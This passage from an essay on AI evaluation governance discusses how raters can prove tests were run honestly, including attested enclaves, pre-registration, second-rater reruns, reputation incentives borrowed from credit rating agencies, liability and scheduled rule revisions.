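A rater may also have to prove that it ran the test it announced, on the model it named. Some chips can create an enclave, a protected space whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside. Outsiders can check this signature, called an attestation, before they send anything to the enclave.

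*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tie a result to a particular model, set of questions and scoring program. The design also lets users check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. This would have settled whether the Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard was the one people could download. The prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 for a version of the same model on an unprotected graphics chip.

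Newer graphics chips have made protected tests much more practical. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret AILuminate prompts in such an enclave. Google didn't have to hand over the model, and AVERI, the non-profit that judged the answers, didn't have to show Google the prompts. This addresses the earlier problem that a developer can record secret questions when a test runs on its servers. The team reports that computing speed fell by less than 5% and that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review.

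The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Enclaves normally protect users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the rated developer. Its services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, but agreed to go ahead. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these gaps and plan to work on them.

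Even a perfect attestation proves only that a certain program gave a certain result. It doesn't show that the questions were sensible, or that the rater hadn't already run the test several times and discarded the results.

### Counting every attempt

An owner can also cheat with sealed samples by secretly registering several versions of the set and showing only the luckiest draw. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and a lottery picks 100 to reveal, it misses every bad item 35% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the chance rises to 88% if the owner can choose among five versions. To prevent this, they propose that the user fix a name for the audit beforehand and that each server accept only one registration under that name. The user then asks the servers directly what they hold, so the owner can't quietly abandon a draw that exposed bad items.

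*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for testing AI research agents. Before the test, the rater registers the model, the rules for choosing results, the statistical analysis and the conditions for stopping. Each audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it.

Repeated attempts are a problem even when everyone knows about them. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 60 cases without a failure. If it takes the test every quarter for three years, it has a 43% chance of passing at least once.

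A rater can make certification harder with each new attempt, but this also blocks acceptable systems. In one of deVadoss's simulations, systems apply for certification 24 times, and some are at the limit of what is acceptable. If the rater applies the same standard each time, at least one unacceptable system gets through in 23% of runs. Halving the permitted chance of error with each new attempt reduces this to 1%, but also reduces the share of acceptable applications that succeed from 94% to 21%. This would work badly for a developer that updates its system every few weeks.

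### A rerun by a second rater

A second rater who repeats a test can catch both mistakes and favouritism. In 2025 Anthropic ran its own safety tests on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported that its reasoning models' strong results matched its internal findings. Two developers checking each other aren't quite independent raters, since each may hope for lenient treatment in return.

Agreement is also less reassuring when both raters use similar judges. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced the AI judge in their comparison of 15 models, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. But both judges were OpenAI models, and the researchers acknowledge that the judges might share a preference for OpenAI's style of answer.

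*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several auditors check the same work and submit sealed votes, so that they can't copy each other. Each auditor puts up a stake, and the design makes dishonest auditors lose money on average. But when most of the auditors are wrong, a scheme that treats the majority's view as the truth can punish the one auditor who noticed a new kind of failure.

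A rater could pass every check so far with a bad test. Suppose its questions are all crude requests for bomb recipes, and none test whether an agent deletes customers' files. The rater can seal those questions, draw them by lottery, run them in an enclave and get the same score from a second rater. Users would then know for certain how the system handled the questions, but they would learn little from it. Someone has to judge which dangers matter, and cryptography can't stop that person from choosing the ones that suit them.

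### Why reputation may not be enough

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a model of credit rating agencies to test an argument often made by raters accused of leniency, that they would never risk their reputation. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those ratings are its main business, the agency is sometimes lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings.

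A better reputation can make a rater worse. The survey *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) explains that an agency with a good reputation can charge more for a high rating, so it gains more by selling one that the client doesn't deserve.

In a simplified version, a rater can sell an undeserved pass for anything from 0, if nobody trusts it, to 10, if everybody does. Each sale carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost the rater future business worth 30, so the expected loss is 6. The rater refuses to sell while the price is below 6, but sells once its reputation pushes the price higher. If exposure would also cost it other business worth 30, the expected loss would be 12. That is more than any client would pay, so the rater would stay honest.

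This is one more advantage that large accounting firms have over specialist AI auditors.

The survey's other findings are discouraging for new AI raters. Reputation works less well when a rater's information is unreliable, because the rater then tends to issue whatever rating people already expect. It also works badly for a newcomer that has to prove itself quickly. If the newcomer truthfully fails a product and nobody launches it, no outcome shows that the newcomer was right. An AI rater that keeps a dangerous model off the market would have the same trouble proving that the model was dangerous.

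A rater can have one reputation among developers and another among users, because developers know more about their own systems and can tell when a rater has been generous. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which an agency becomes known as lenient among its clients without investors noticing. Publishing the results of sealed follow-up samples would make this harder, because users would also see when a certified system did badly.

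Reputation matters even less when the law requires a rating, which helps explain why the big credit rating agencies kept much of their power after their failures in the financial crisis.

### Liability and the loss of a licence

Liability can make a rater pay for the harm that follows when it passes a system carelessly or dishonestly. But a victim has to connect the harm to the rating, and the rater has to have enough money or insurance to pay. If a court orders a small audit firm with assets of 5 to pay damages of 100, the firm can lose at most 5.

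If every wrong verdict led to a lawsuit, auditors might refuse difficult cases or fill their reports with warnings. Brundage and colleagues want laws to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while still leaving victims someone to hold responsible. The law could reasonably treat a rater more harshly for breaking its own published rule than for making an honest mistake. With sealed records, a court could check whether the rater had changed its test cases and would not have to decide whether the cases were good.

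Oversight can catch problems before anyone is harmed. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. This overseer could punish poor work by revoking an auditor's accreditation.

This threat also has a commitment problem. If only three firms can audit advanced AI and the law requires an audit, banning one of them might delay every launch. The overseer may then back down, as a lenient rater does when a client's launch is at stake. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to carry out. It would also help to license enough auditors that the market could do without any one of them.

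British rules for credit rating agencies show what routine oversight involves. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out its expectations in its *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026). An agency must apply its published method consistently and justify, document and disclose any exception. Staff with no commercial role review the methods at least once a year. The agency must promptly tell the FCA about any error in a method or its application, even if no rating changes, and the FCA may make spot checks.

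Few AI raters work under a similar system. The rule on exceptions would be easy to adopt and would have covered Arena's unexplained decision to count only recent votes for one Anthropic model. The regulator's power to check also matters, because a rater that makes secret exceptions is unlikely to document them all.

### How often to change the rule

Binding a rater tightly to its rule has a drawback, because AI changes quickly. A rater that has promised not to change its rule for a year may have to certify systems against the previous year's dangers. Allowing the rater to revise the rule at any time lets it keep up, but also lets it find an excuse to drop a test that its largest client has just failed.

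Scheduled revisions limit a rater's freedom to change its rule. If new dangers appear at random times and the rater revises its rule once a year, the average wait between a danger appearing and the next revision is six months. Giving developers three months' notice of each revision raises the average to nine months. With quarterly revisions and the same notice, the average falls to four and a half months, but a developer with a year-long safety project will see about four revisions before it finishes. The developer could know at the start which rule will apply at the end only if the rater gave a full year's notice.

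The rater can avoid some of this conflict by separating the grade from the warning. When the rater finds a new danger, it can test for that danger at once and publish the result next to the grade, but leave the grade's formula unchanged until the next scheduled edition. Users get the information promptly, and developers are still graded by the formula they worked toward. But many buyers will look only at the grade and miss the warning.

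Some dangers are too serious for a note beside the grade, so the rater also needs a rule for emergencies. The rater could define an emergency in advance, apply any emergency change to every developer, explain the change publicly, and let it lapse at the next scheduled revision unless the rater confirms it. Allowing only stricter changes would stop the rater from using an emergency to help a client, but it would leave a faulty question in place. A hostile rater could still raise the pass mark after developers had paid for their safety work.

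The rater can also decide beforehand when a certificate will end. deVadoss proposes that it lapse on a set date, when the developer changes the system, or when monitoring shows too many failures. No one then has to choose between upsetting a client and leaving a bad certificate in force. In his simulations, when a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor detected the change after an average of 55 requests. When the rate rose only to 8%, it detected the change in only 45% of runs, so periodic audits would still be necessary.

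### Separating the rule-maker from the assessor

Both scheduled and emergency changes to the rule are safer if the people who make them don't gain from the next verdict. One body could write the rule while others apply it, as with European standards and the notified bodies that assess products against them. A client then can't get a softer rule by threatening to leave its assessor, though it may still get a more lenient interpretation.

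A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang suggests that some separation helps even within one company. According to Jeon and Lovo, the study found that, within a credit rating agency, the division that issued new CDO ratings used more generous assumptions than the division that monitored existing ones. The monitoring division had less to gain from pleasing clients.

Separating rule-writing from assessment has a drawback, because assessors are often the first to see that a rule has stopped working. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. A workable compromise would let assessors add tests but not remove any, and report the extra results without changing the verdict. The body that writes the rule could then decide whether to include those tests in the next edition.

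A separate rule-maker can also be slow, or listen too much to the companies it writes rules for. The EU had separate standard-setters, and it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because their technical standards were unfinished. A rule-maker therefore needs a deadline and an interim rule that applies if the deadline is missed.
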